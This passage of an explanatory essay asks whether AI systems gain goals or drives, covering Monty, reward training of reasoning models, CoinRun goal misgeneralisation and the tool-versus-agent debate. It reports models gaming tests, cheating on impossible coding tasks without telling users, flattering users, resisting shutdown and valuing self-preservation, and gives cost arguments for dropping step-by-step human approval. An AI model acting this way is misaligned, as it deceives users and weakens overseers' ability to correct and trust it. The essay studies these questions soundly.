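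Each learning module also contains a goal-state generator, which proposes where the sensor should go next. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) explains how it chooses. Suppose the two leading hypotheses are a mug and a soup can. The generator lays one stored model over the other and measures how far each point on the mug is from the nearest point on the can. If a point on the mug's wall is 2 millimetres from the can and a point on the handle is 40, it sends the sensor to the handle, where the two hypotheses' predictions differ most. When several modules propose goal-states, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence. None of this requires a reward, and Monty doesn't have to learn the procedure again for each new object.

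The researchers tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, where guessing would be right about 1 per cent of the time:

| Condition | Objects recognised |
|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% |
| Noisy sensors | 95.1% |
| New rotations | 93.0% |
| Noisy sensors and new rotations | 88.1% |
| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% |

Monty also learns from very little data. After eight views of each object, or roughly 600 views in all, it recognised about 88 per cent of objects in new positions. The goal-states contributed only a little to this. Monty was already good at following edges with a finger-like sensor, and adding the goal-state generator raised its accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28.

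These results support Hawkins on a narrow point, that a machine can build useful models of objects without any reward. But during training the researchers gave Monty each object's identity and orientation, and showed it one object at a time. The Thousand Brains Project's *Capabilities of the System* lists changing the world to achieve goals as work in progress, along with recognising whether a stapler is open or closed, and leaves language and abstract concepts for later. Monty is therefore a long way from the machine in Hawkins's argument, and it can't yet show whether his learning procedure would be enough for science or engineering.

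### Where the first goal comes from

The project has explained how a future Monty might make coffee. A module with knowledge of coffee machines would receive the goal-state "brewed coffee is in the machine" and pass simpler goal-states to other modules or to the motor system. *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a post on the project's forum, gives the modules different areas of knowledge, such as planning a day, the layout of the kitchen, and power buttons, and the system would use each module as needed.

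The chain has to start somewhere, and in the white paper it starts with an "innate requirement". Another forum post, *Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?*, suggests that the request for coffee might come from a module whose goal is to reduce the agent's mental fatigue. The post says that the highest goals in a brain probably come from "old brain" structures like the hypothalamus and basal ganglia, but that a human programmer might set Monty's. Hawkins takes the same position.

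Monty's goal-states are goals in the ordinary sense, because Monty selects its movements to bring them about. *State -> Message, GoalState -> Goal* reports that the project has renamed them "goals" in its code. But going to the handle is an instrumental goal, a step towards identifying the object rather than a motive. It matters only while Monty is unsure what the object is, and in the current experiments Monty usually stops once it has decided.

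The purpose behind the step is harder to dismiss. According to the forum post on motivation, a learning module with no outside goal has a default "motivation" to predict what it is sensing and to learn about what it doesn't understand. The programmers built this in as fixed ways of moving. It is a very simple form of the curiosity that Hole gave his tool, and Monty doesn't yet have much control over it. The Thousand Brains Project's *Implement Switching Between Learning and Inference-Focused Policies* notes that the system can't switch flexibly from exploring in order to learn to exploring in order to recognise.

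Monty also weakens Hole's assurance that a tool based on this theory wouldn't set sub-goals in advance, since Monty chooses the mug's handle as a target before it moves. This is harmless when Monty has only a sensor and a mug. But a coffee-making Monty with a model of its own off switch might add "the switch stays on" to its chain of goal-states because, like Russell's robot, it couldn't finish its task if it were switched off.

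Monty's builders do not insist on modelling alone either. Their white paper includes plans to add reinforcement learning, and Leadholm and colleagues point out that there is plenty of evidence for it in the brain.

### Habits of thought

A reader asked Byrnes in 2021 whether an artificial neocortex that could learn without a Judge would be the perfect tool AI. Byrnes answered that he had found the idea appealing for a month or two a couple of years earlier, but now doubted that such a machine could be competent enough to matter.

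He pictures the neocortex as many small models that compete for influence. A model gains influence when it predicts correctly and when it leads to reward. Without reward, the brain has no good way to choose between self-fulfilling predictions. If predicting "I will move my arm" makes the arm move, the prediction is correct, but "I will keep my arm still" would have been just as correct.

The same is true of thinking. Someone stuck on a geometry problem might predict "I will try a simpler case first" or "I will keep staring at the diagram". Either prediction comes true if they act on it, so learning which habit is better takes reward for solving the problem, not just accurate prediction. Byrnes accepted that a machine might answer a tricky question without working through it in steps, as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, seemed to. But he thought that harder questions require a machine to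 learn how to break a problem down, brainstorm and abandon dead ends. He allowed that a machine might be able to learn this without rewards, and he didn't want to discourage people from looking for a way.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to language models. A model in pretraining predicts text that people wrote, so its predictions aren't self-fulfilling. If good mathematicians often try a simpler case, the model can learn to write "let us try a simpler case" by imitation. Imitation has limits, since published solutions usually leave out failed attempts. The mathematicians also cared about solving the problem and published what worked, so a model that learns from them benefits from human drives without having any. That may be good enough for an engineer, but it isn't evidence that a system with no drives could have discovered the methods by itself.

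### What reward added

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment that tests Byrnes's prediction quite closely. It took a pretrained language model and gave it problems, many of them in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program could check. The model got a reward for a correct answer and for setting out its work in the required format. DeepSeek did not show it examples of good reasoning first. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 71 per cent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, on a single try, up from 15.6 per cent before this training.

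R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and it began to check its earlier steps. Byrnes thought a machine would need reward to learn these habits. The reward was nothing like hunger, though, and the finished model no longer receives it. The engineers' objective was to produce more correct answers, but that doesn't settle whether such training also leaves the model with goals of its own.

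The gain doesn't show that reward *created* the ability. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain problem on 5 per cent of its tries. In 64 independent tries, it will solve the problem at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96

This model would look almost helpless on a test that allows one try and nearly perfect on a test that allows 64. If reinforcement learning then raised its success rate on one try to 70 per cent, the model would be far more useful, but it would be finding a solution that it could already find before that training.

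In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with their reward-trained versions, giving each up to hundreds of tries at each problem. The reward-trained versions did much better on a single try, but as the number of tries grew, the pretrained models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training had mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce, and had sometimes narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

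Lucky guesses could account for some of this result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 256 tries about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read a sample of the solutions to the hardest problems and found sound reasoning behind most of them, which partly addresses this concern.

The other reason is that an average can mislead. A model that scores 5 per cent on a whole test might have a small chance on every problem, or it might always solve one in 20 and never the rest. More tries help only in the first case. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small pretrained model that solved 10 per cent of 120 AIME problems on one try. If it had a 10 per cent chance on each, it should have solved 81 per cent of them within 16 tries. It solved 30 per cent, and the version trained by reward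 solved 40 per cent.

Something also has to pick the right answer out of the 64. A program can do this for a proof or a piece of software, but 64 possible diagnoses don't help a doctor much. Where a checker exists, it marks answers as right or wrong, as the reward does in training. Repeated sampling therefore moves the judging from the model's training to its use. It still needs something like Byrnes's Judge, although in mathematics the Judge is easy to write.

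### Clever sampling and borrowed words

In 2025, Aayush Karan and Yilun Du proposed a method that needs no checker and makes a model favour whole solutions to which it already assigns a high probability. If the model gives one solution a probability of 0.02 and another 0.01, raising both to the fourth power turns odds of 2 to 1 into 16 to 1. The model can't list every possible solution, so the method writes a draft, rewrites it from some point onward, and uses the model's probabilities for the two versions to determine whether to keep the new one. Karan and Du reported results close to those of reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, without further training.

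This result gave some support to the idea that prediction might be enough, but it has not carried over well to harder problems. Zhang and colleagues used the same method on three pretrained models and found that it raised their scores on MATH-500 by 2 to 4 percentage points, while the versions trained by reward stayed about 10 points ahead. On AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain. It also made the models more likely to repeat themselves or run out of space before giving an answer. The models were small and the length of their answers was limited, so the method might do better with larger models.

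Zhang and colleagues then asked which of the reward-trained model's choices made the difference. They let the pretrained model write the solutions, but ran the reward-trained model alongside it. Wherever the two models' first choices for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed, they used the reward-trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions. The results on the 120 AIME problems were:

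| How the answer was written | Solved on one try |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | 10.0% |
| Pretrained model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own first choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Using the reward-trained model's choice wherever they differ | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model alone | 19.3% |

So a few borrowed words recovered about nine tenths of the gain. The reward-trained model usually opens its answers with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third. It presumably leads the pretrained model to work through a problem as if thinking aloud, a style it had already learned from text.

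The later words helped more. The reward-trained model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, whereas the pretrained model hardly ever does. Zhang and colleagues tried inserting such words by fixed rules, but this didn't produce the same benefit, which seems to come from stopping to check at the right times. They cite earlier work by Venhoff and colleagues, who similarly concluded that models trained to reason mainly learn when to use methods the pretrained model already has.

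This is close to what Byrnes predicted, though he may have overestimated how much a machine would have to learn from reward. The pretrained model had most of the necessary knowledge and could write 96 per cent of each solution, but it was poor at choosing the next step in its reasoning. Even the combined system depended on reward for those choices, because it needed the reward-trained model at every step. Given 256 tries, however, the combined system solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the reward-trained model, whose answers are less varied.

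### Can reward teach something new?

Reinforcement learning has a weakness as a source of new abilities. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts will include a success less than 2 per cent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs to learn from these problems. It argues that a curriculum, in which easier problems prepare the model for harder ones, can teach it to solve problems that the pretrained model could not solve even with many tries.

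*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason why this might work. Long solutions consist of short steps, and rewarding the model on problems it can already solve can improve those steps. In an invented example, a model gets each of a solution's 20 steps right 70 per cent of the time, so it completes the whole solution on about 0.08 per cent of tries and has only a 5 per cent chance of completing it at least once in 64 tries. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the solution on 36 per cent of tries.

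Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, since every step was already available to the pretrained model. But the practical difference is large. Someone who sampled the pretrained model for an afternoon would conclude that it couldn't solve the problem, and for most purposes would be right. The example also suggests why Yue and colleagues' result may not extend to long tasks. Repeated sampling makes up for an unreliable model when solutions are short, but the number of tries needed grows very quickly with the number of steps, and an agent that works for hours has to get many more than 20 steps right.

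For now, developers pretrain the strongest models to predict and then train them with reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks with answers that a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this second stage as central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Companies use whatever works soonest and costs least, so their choice doesn't prove that prediction alone could never produce an equally capable machine. But nobody has yet built such a machine. Bengio wants to, and he plans to leave the searching and experimenting to separate code around his predictor.

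### Agents need world models, but do world models make agents?

Hawkins might cite in support a theorem that Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. They proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, fixed rules, and a route from every state to every other. The agent can observe its current state, receives goals that take many steps, and achieves them nearly as often as the best possible agent would.

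The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time. Before pressing it 100 times, the agent chooses whether success will mean the door opening more than 50 times or opening 50 times or fewer. A competent agent will choose the first. If the dividing line moves from 50 to 90, it will choose the second. An observer can work out the probability that the door opens by moving the line and noting where the agent switches its choice, which will be near 70. Doing the same for every action in every state recovers the rules of the whole environment. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more competent and pursues longer goals. Agents that care only about the next step need no such model.

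This supports Hawkins's view that a world model is central to intelligence, since no agent could be good at many long tasks without one. It also counts against the idea that reward could produce a general agent made only of reflexes. But the agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that the information can be recovered from its behaviour. This doesn't imply that it has a separate part for modelling that an engineer could remove and use alone.

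The theorem also assumes an agent that already achieves goals and shows that it has a world model. Hawkins would need a proof of the converse, that a system with a world model is capable. Every good taxi driver in a city knows its streets, but someone who knows the streets may not be able to drive.

A program with a perfect model of a finite environment, a goal and unlimited computing time could compare every possible plan and choose the best. In practice, there are too many plans to compare. Ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give 10^20 plans, most of them useless. A practical machine needs some way to tell early on which plans are worth considering, and so far engineers have had the most success in teaching this through reward.

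## Do trained models acquire goals that nobody designed?

Hawkins thinks a machine will have motives only if its designers deliberately add them, but training might produce goals that no designer chose. A model could pick up goals from the people whose writing it imitates. Training could also strengthen a habit that happened to increase reward. Or a model could learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Researchers first demonstrated this last possibility in a simple video game.

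### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a program to play the game. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

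The trained program played well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Running right was probably easier to learn, because it doesn't require recognising a coin. The reward was exactly what the researchers intended, so this is a small example of what Byrnes calls inner misalignment.

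A character that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. The follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023) found that a program trained in the same way got the randomly placed coin on 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline. Even that small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The problem was easy to fix once the researchers knew about it. When they placed the coin randomly on just 2 per cent of training levels, the program ran past it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins throughout the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But somebody had to think of varying the coin's position, and a language model learns from so much material that nobody can list everything the model might learn to pursue instead of the intended goal.

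In another game from the 2021 study, the program learned to treat a means as an end. It earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then gave it mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The program routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward. Byrnes's Mars robot would make the same mistake if it kept looking for lubricant after its engineers had cancelled the colony.

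"Run right" might be a reflex rather than a goal. To tell the difference, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the program's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following an unoptimised set of rules. They call the program goal-directed if the first probability is higher. They calculated this in a simple grid world, but doing so was impractical for CoinRun, so the claim that the CoinRun program had a goal rests on how it behaved.

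Hawkins could also point out that these programs were agents trained by reward from the start, whereas his map is not. That reply works for the map, but not for the construction robots on Mars if they learn their work through reward.

### Imitating people who have drives

Language models are first trained to predict text, and human writing is full of fear, ambition and the wish to go on living. Bengio and colleagues think that learning to imitate such text plausibly leads a model to imitate the drives behind it.

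*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested part of this idea by training four versions of a language model on text that differed in what it said about AI. All four then went through the same post-training, which included 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The versions trained on favourable accounts of AI still behaved better than the baselines. What people write about AI can therefore affect how an AI behaves, and ordinary safety training doesn't fully remove the effect. However, the result concerns good and bad behaviour in general, and a model can behave badly without pursuing a goal.

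If human-like goals came mainly from imitation, they should be most obvious before post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that pretrained models predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. Post-training makes a model less like people, but the model could end up with fewer goals or just different ones.

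*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested more directly how a model responds to an incentive to do wrong. It compared the probability that OLMo-3, an openly available model, gave to a wrongful option when judging a situation and when acting in it. After pretraining alone, across 359 scenarios with such an incentive, the model gave the wrongful option 4.1 percentage points more probability when acting than when judging. With the incentive removed, the difference was 2.4 points, so the incentive added 1.7. The model had never received a reward at this stage, yet it already responded slightly to incentives, presumably because the people in its training text do.

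The gap between judging and acting remained after post-training. One stage of post-training, which teaches a model to produce the answers people prefer, also moved the model 1.1 points towards the advantageous option even when nothing was at stake. The effects are small, and the researchers don't treat the figures as a strict before-and-after comparison, because the plain-text format a pretrained model needs gives misleading readings for a chat model.

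### Reward for whatever worked

If people rate flattering answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter, whether or not its designers wanted it to. AI researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traced the origin of this tendency by examining which questions a model gives way on under pressure. Models that started from the same pretrained model gave way on different questions if their post-training differed. On one set of moral questions, an earlier stage of a model's own post-training predicted its final pattern with a score of 0.85 to 0.98. A different course of post-training from the same starting point scored at most 0.44, and the pretrained model at most 0.15. So post-training created most of the pattern, but one group of models that went straight from pretraining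 to reinforcement learning was an exception, with patterns that still resembled the pretrained model's more closely.

Reward can also teach cheating, because a model can sometimes pass the tests that check its code without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked how often models really solved the problem alongside the reward they received. Cheating rose sharply at about the point where real success stopped rising or began to fall. The models then also cheated on coding problems they hadn't been trained on, though less often on harder ones. A trick specific to one kind of task wouldn't have worked on these problems, so the models had probably learned something more general, such as "make the tests pass".

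In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the effects can spread much further. They gave a model information about how to exploit loopholes in real coding tasks, then trained it on those tasks with reinforcement learning. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, including tests for deception and sabotage. The spread largely disappeared when the researchers told the model in its training instructions that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable. The model still learned the same shortcuts, so the cheating alone can't have caused the wider change. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who break rules in one way tend to break them in others, and that rewarding it for cheating led it to imitate this broader pattern.

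### Do models have consistent preferences?

One way to look for goals is to ask a model to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its choices form a cycle, so the outcomes can't be ranked. Random choices among three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time.

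The researchers then estimated how much each model valued each outcome. They gave every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and fitted these numbers to the model's choices:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average value of 2 and y of 1, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better. They also rated a situation more highly when it was likely to lead to a good outcome, and were less favourable towards futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models, but said the results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

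Some of the values were disturbing, and presumably nobody at OpenAI intended them. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own well-being mattered more than a middle-class American's.

These rankings depend on what the model is doing when someone asks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices to five models, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5.

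Self-preservation was among the less stable subjects. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. A person with a strong wish to survive wouldn't lose it by switching from an essay to a news article. The stable part of the ranking, such as putting nuclear war near the bottom, could simply reflect knowledge of what people value.

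A hypothetical choice also has no consequences for the model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. For instance, a model could choose to alphabetize 20 words or 40, or to write clues for 20 crossword answers or 40. When tasks required the same amount of writing, most models chose the shorter version more often if the work was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Developers have no obvious reason to train models to dislike tedious work, since people buy them to do it.

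Wang and colleagues also let the models write about anything they liked, then created questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly all the models preferred these questions to real ones from Quora, often by a wide margin. The researchers call this "leisure" seeking. A simpler explanation is that a system trained to produce likely text picks the question whose answer it was already most likely to write. The models' dislike of tedium might likewise come from their training text, in which people complain about dull work. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no access to the models before post-training.

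### Who supplied the goal?

Some models have resisted being shut down or worked around restrictions, in tests and in use. Bengio and many other researchers see this as a warning that training can produce goals nobody specified. Critics reply that in many of the tests, the testers specified the goal.

For *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026), Amanda Gefter read the transcripts behind some well-known examples. One came from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had told a London audience that a chatbot really didn't want to be shut down. In the transcript she found for the story, researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, adding that "nothing else matters". They had also given it a company email that explained the threat to this goal in great detail.

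Hinton told Gefter that he had based his remarks on a passage in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4. He also gave a version of Russell's coffee argument, that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to survive to achieve its goals. That argument only assumes that the agent has a goal, so it can apply even when the prompt supplies the goal. But Hinton's lecture implied that *training* had given the model a wish to survive, and a test that supplies a goal in the prompt gives no evidence of that.

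The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Gefter that people don't reason this way either. Someone you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering resources to make sure nobody can stop them. That is true, but people have many other goals that keep them from doing so. The tests are meant partly to find out whether a trained model has anything similar.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a more systematic case. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn to sign in sentences. When he studied the recordings, he found the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it.

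Critics argue that studies of scheming rely too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions. In one widely cited study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Following instructions would explain this result as well as scheming would. A model ordered both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown has to disobey one of the orders. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better would face much the same conflict, but its answer wouldn't alarm anyone.

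Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending", which one paper uses 137 times. A language model can play many characters. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't revealed a wish to hurt anyone, and the performance doesn't predict what the actor will do after the show. The same caution applies to questionnaires. In 2023, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models with more training on human ratings more often said they preferred to avoid shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which recounts this finding, warns that such answers don't demonstrate a motive.

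Comparing a model to an actor is less reassuring when the model's actions have real consequences. Mitchell, who is sceptical about AI survival instincts, told Gefter that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only role-playing. An actor also has a life outside the part that limits what they will do in it, and a model may have nothing comparable. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the risk deserves serious study. They point out that human writing is full of schemes a model could copy, and that agents already set themselves small goals nobody gave them, such as downloading software they need.

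Some newer studies avoid several of these faults. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) registered its tests in advance and reported all 600 trials. It gave five models coding tasks that a contradictory test made impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 trials and reported the faulty test in 238. The other three models cheated in 264 of 360 trials and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of those 264. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its trials, although it had never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas.

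All five models had the same tasks, so the wording of the tasks can't explain why some cheated and others didn't. The difference must come from the models, most likely from how their developers trained them. This is good evidence that training can leave a model with a lasting tendency to do things its users wouldn't want, and that developers can prevent it, at least on tasks like these.

### Effort without desire

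Such a tendency, like a chess program's goal, doesn't require a drive. One sign of a drive in animals is that they try harder, and researchers have begun to measure how hard models try.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. They first tested each skill separately, to work out how well a model could do if it used all its abilities, and then calculated:

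goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its skills allow − random result)

Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 centimetres and a model's skills would allow one of 18. If the model builds one of 17, its score is 2/3. Most of the models scored below 1 on some tasks, usually because they took too few measurements. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but scores still fell short of 1.

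These models date from early 2025 or before, and current agents keep working for much longer. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that a model may fall short because it also learned in training to be brief or finish quickly. An apparent lack of motivation could therefore be the effect of another learned goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a newer test in which an agent coped well with tasks that required intermediate goals, but things that merely looked like goals could distract it.

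Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether the outcomes a model prefers can motivate it. They first worked out the preferences of seven models, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Judges who didn't know what the sponsor had promised compared the results:

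| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A highly preferred outcome, rather than a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, rather than none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, rather than none | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better when told to, but they didn't reliably do so to bring about an outcome they preferred, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 lives. They resemble the patients with auto-activation deficit, who followed instructions but didn't try harder for money. The comparison isn't exact, because the patients still reacted emotionally to the money, and nobody knows whether the models have anything like that reaction.

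The models did write worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring what the sponsor would fund. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. A trained aversion may therefore affect how well a model works even though its preferences about most other things don't. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and they acknowledge that goal-like behaviour could appear in other settings.

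The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo sets a much higher standard for a drive. He told Gefter that a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which would fall apart unless the machine kept maintaining it. A language model's output has no effect on whether the model holds together. He thinks survival would have to be the central concern of a machine with such a body, rather than a sub-goal, and that the machine might well refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too dangerous.

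By that standard, no current model has a drive, and Hawkins is right that nobody will build one by accident. But a program without a drive can still act in ways its designers didn't intend, as the CoinRun program did when it ran past the coin.

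## Will builders leave the goals out?

Even if engineers could build a capable machine with no goals, they or their customers might still give it some. Hawkins expects them to, since he wants robots that will build things on Mars. A goal-free machine makes the world safer only if people don't add goals to it later, and writers on AI risk have argued since 2012 about whether they would.

### The Google Maps argument

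In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donations to the institute, which worked on the safety of future AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can ask for another. He said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, such as the speed of a journey. A tool then shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool and that a very intelligent machine probably could too. As a tool, it would have no reason to deceive its users, because it wouldn't want anything.

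If the two programs differ only in their last step, though, anyone who has the tool can make an agent by replacing "display" with "execute". Karnofsky also allowed that a tool might propose collecting more data, and that people could stop reviewing some of these proposals once they had seen the process work. Skipping reviews is a sensible way to save time, but it gradually makes the tool more like an agent.

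Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to program. A planning tool has to work out what the user wants, predict the results of plans, search a vast number of them without checking each one, and explain its choice. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure a cancer, no doctor can confirm the prediction by reading the sequence. If engineers score the tool by how well things turn out for its users, it may give users a false explanation that leads them to do the right thing. Bengio's work on honest prediction addresses this last problem, since his training method does not reward an answer for its effects.

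Yudkowsky also doubted that giving advice is the natural role for software. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and a program that trades shares in microseconds can't wait for a person to approve each trade.

A forum post called *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool with no desire for freedom might still recommend becoming an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan that uses only the resources they control, those resources include the tool itself. It may be cleverer than anything else they have, so the best plan may be to let it run as an agent.

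### What 200 approvals cost

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will earn more money than tools and be more intelligent.

The argument about money relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, better software can make the system at most twice as fast.

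Suppose an office job has 200 steps and an agent needs one minute for each. If a person spends five minutes approving every step, the approvals take:

200 × 5 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours

With a single half-hour review at the end, the whole job takes less than 4 hours instead of 20, and at $60 an hour the person's time costs $30 instead of $1,000. If the agent later becomes ten times faster, the job with approvals still takes 17 hours, while the job with one review takes 50 minutes. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as agents become faster.

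Step-by-step approval is still worth paying for when mistakes are expensive. Suppose that on one job in 100, it would catch a serious mistake that the final review misses. The extra $970 is then worth spending if such a mistake costs more than $97,000, which is plausible for a bank transfer but not for a restaurant booking. If only five of the steps could do lasting damage, a company can instead have a person approve just those five and review the finished job in 55 minutes.

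Branwen also doubts that human approval achieves much, because people who mostly accept a machine's choices lose the skill to judge them. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, people at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, the human players' mistakes increasingly decided games. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and human judgement should stay useful for longer in work where people disagree about what counts as success.

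### Choosing what to learn

Branwen's claim about intelligence is a more serious problem for Hawkins and Bengio, because it implies that a machine unable to act will also be worse at prediction.

A machine that chooses its own examples can learn from far fewer. Suppose a cable snaps at some load below 1,000 kilograms, and a machine has to find that load to within a kilogram. With randomly chosen loads, it would need a thousand tests or more. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Neural networks also do better when they can choose which part of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which data to train on next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it needed to play against itself to become better than any human.

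Branwen also gives a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it loses nothing by being able to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't show how large the advantage is, and it has no bearing on safety.

Much of what Branwen counts as agency happens inside a computation. A rule that picks the middle of a range is not a wish to change the world, and neither is the rule that sends Monty's sensor to the handle of a mug. Engineers could add many such rules without giving a machine any preference about the world outside. But experiments do affect the world, and Bengio would leave those to separate code. Language models are also partial evidence against Branwen, since they get most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text. However, developers then improve them with reward, as Branwen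 would expect.

### Useful, cheap or accidental

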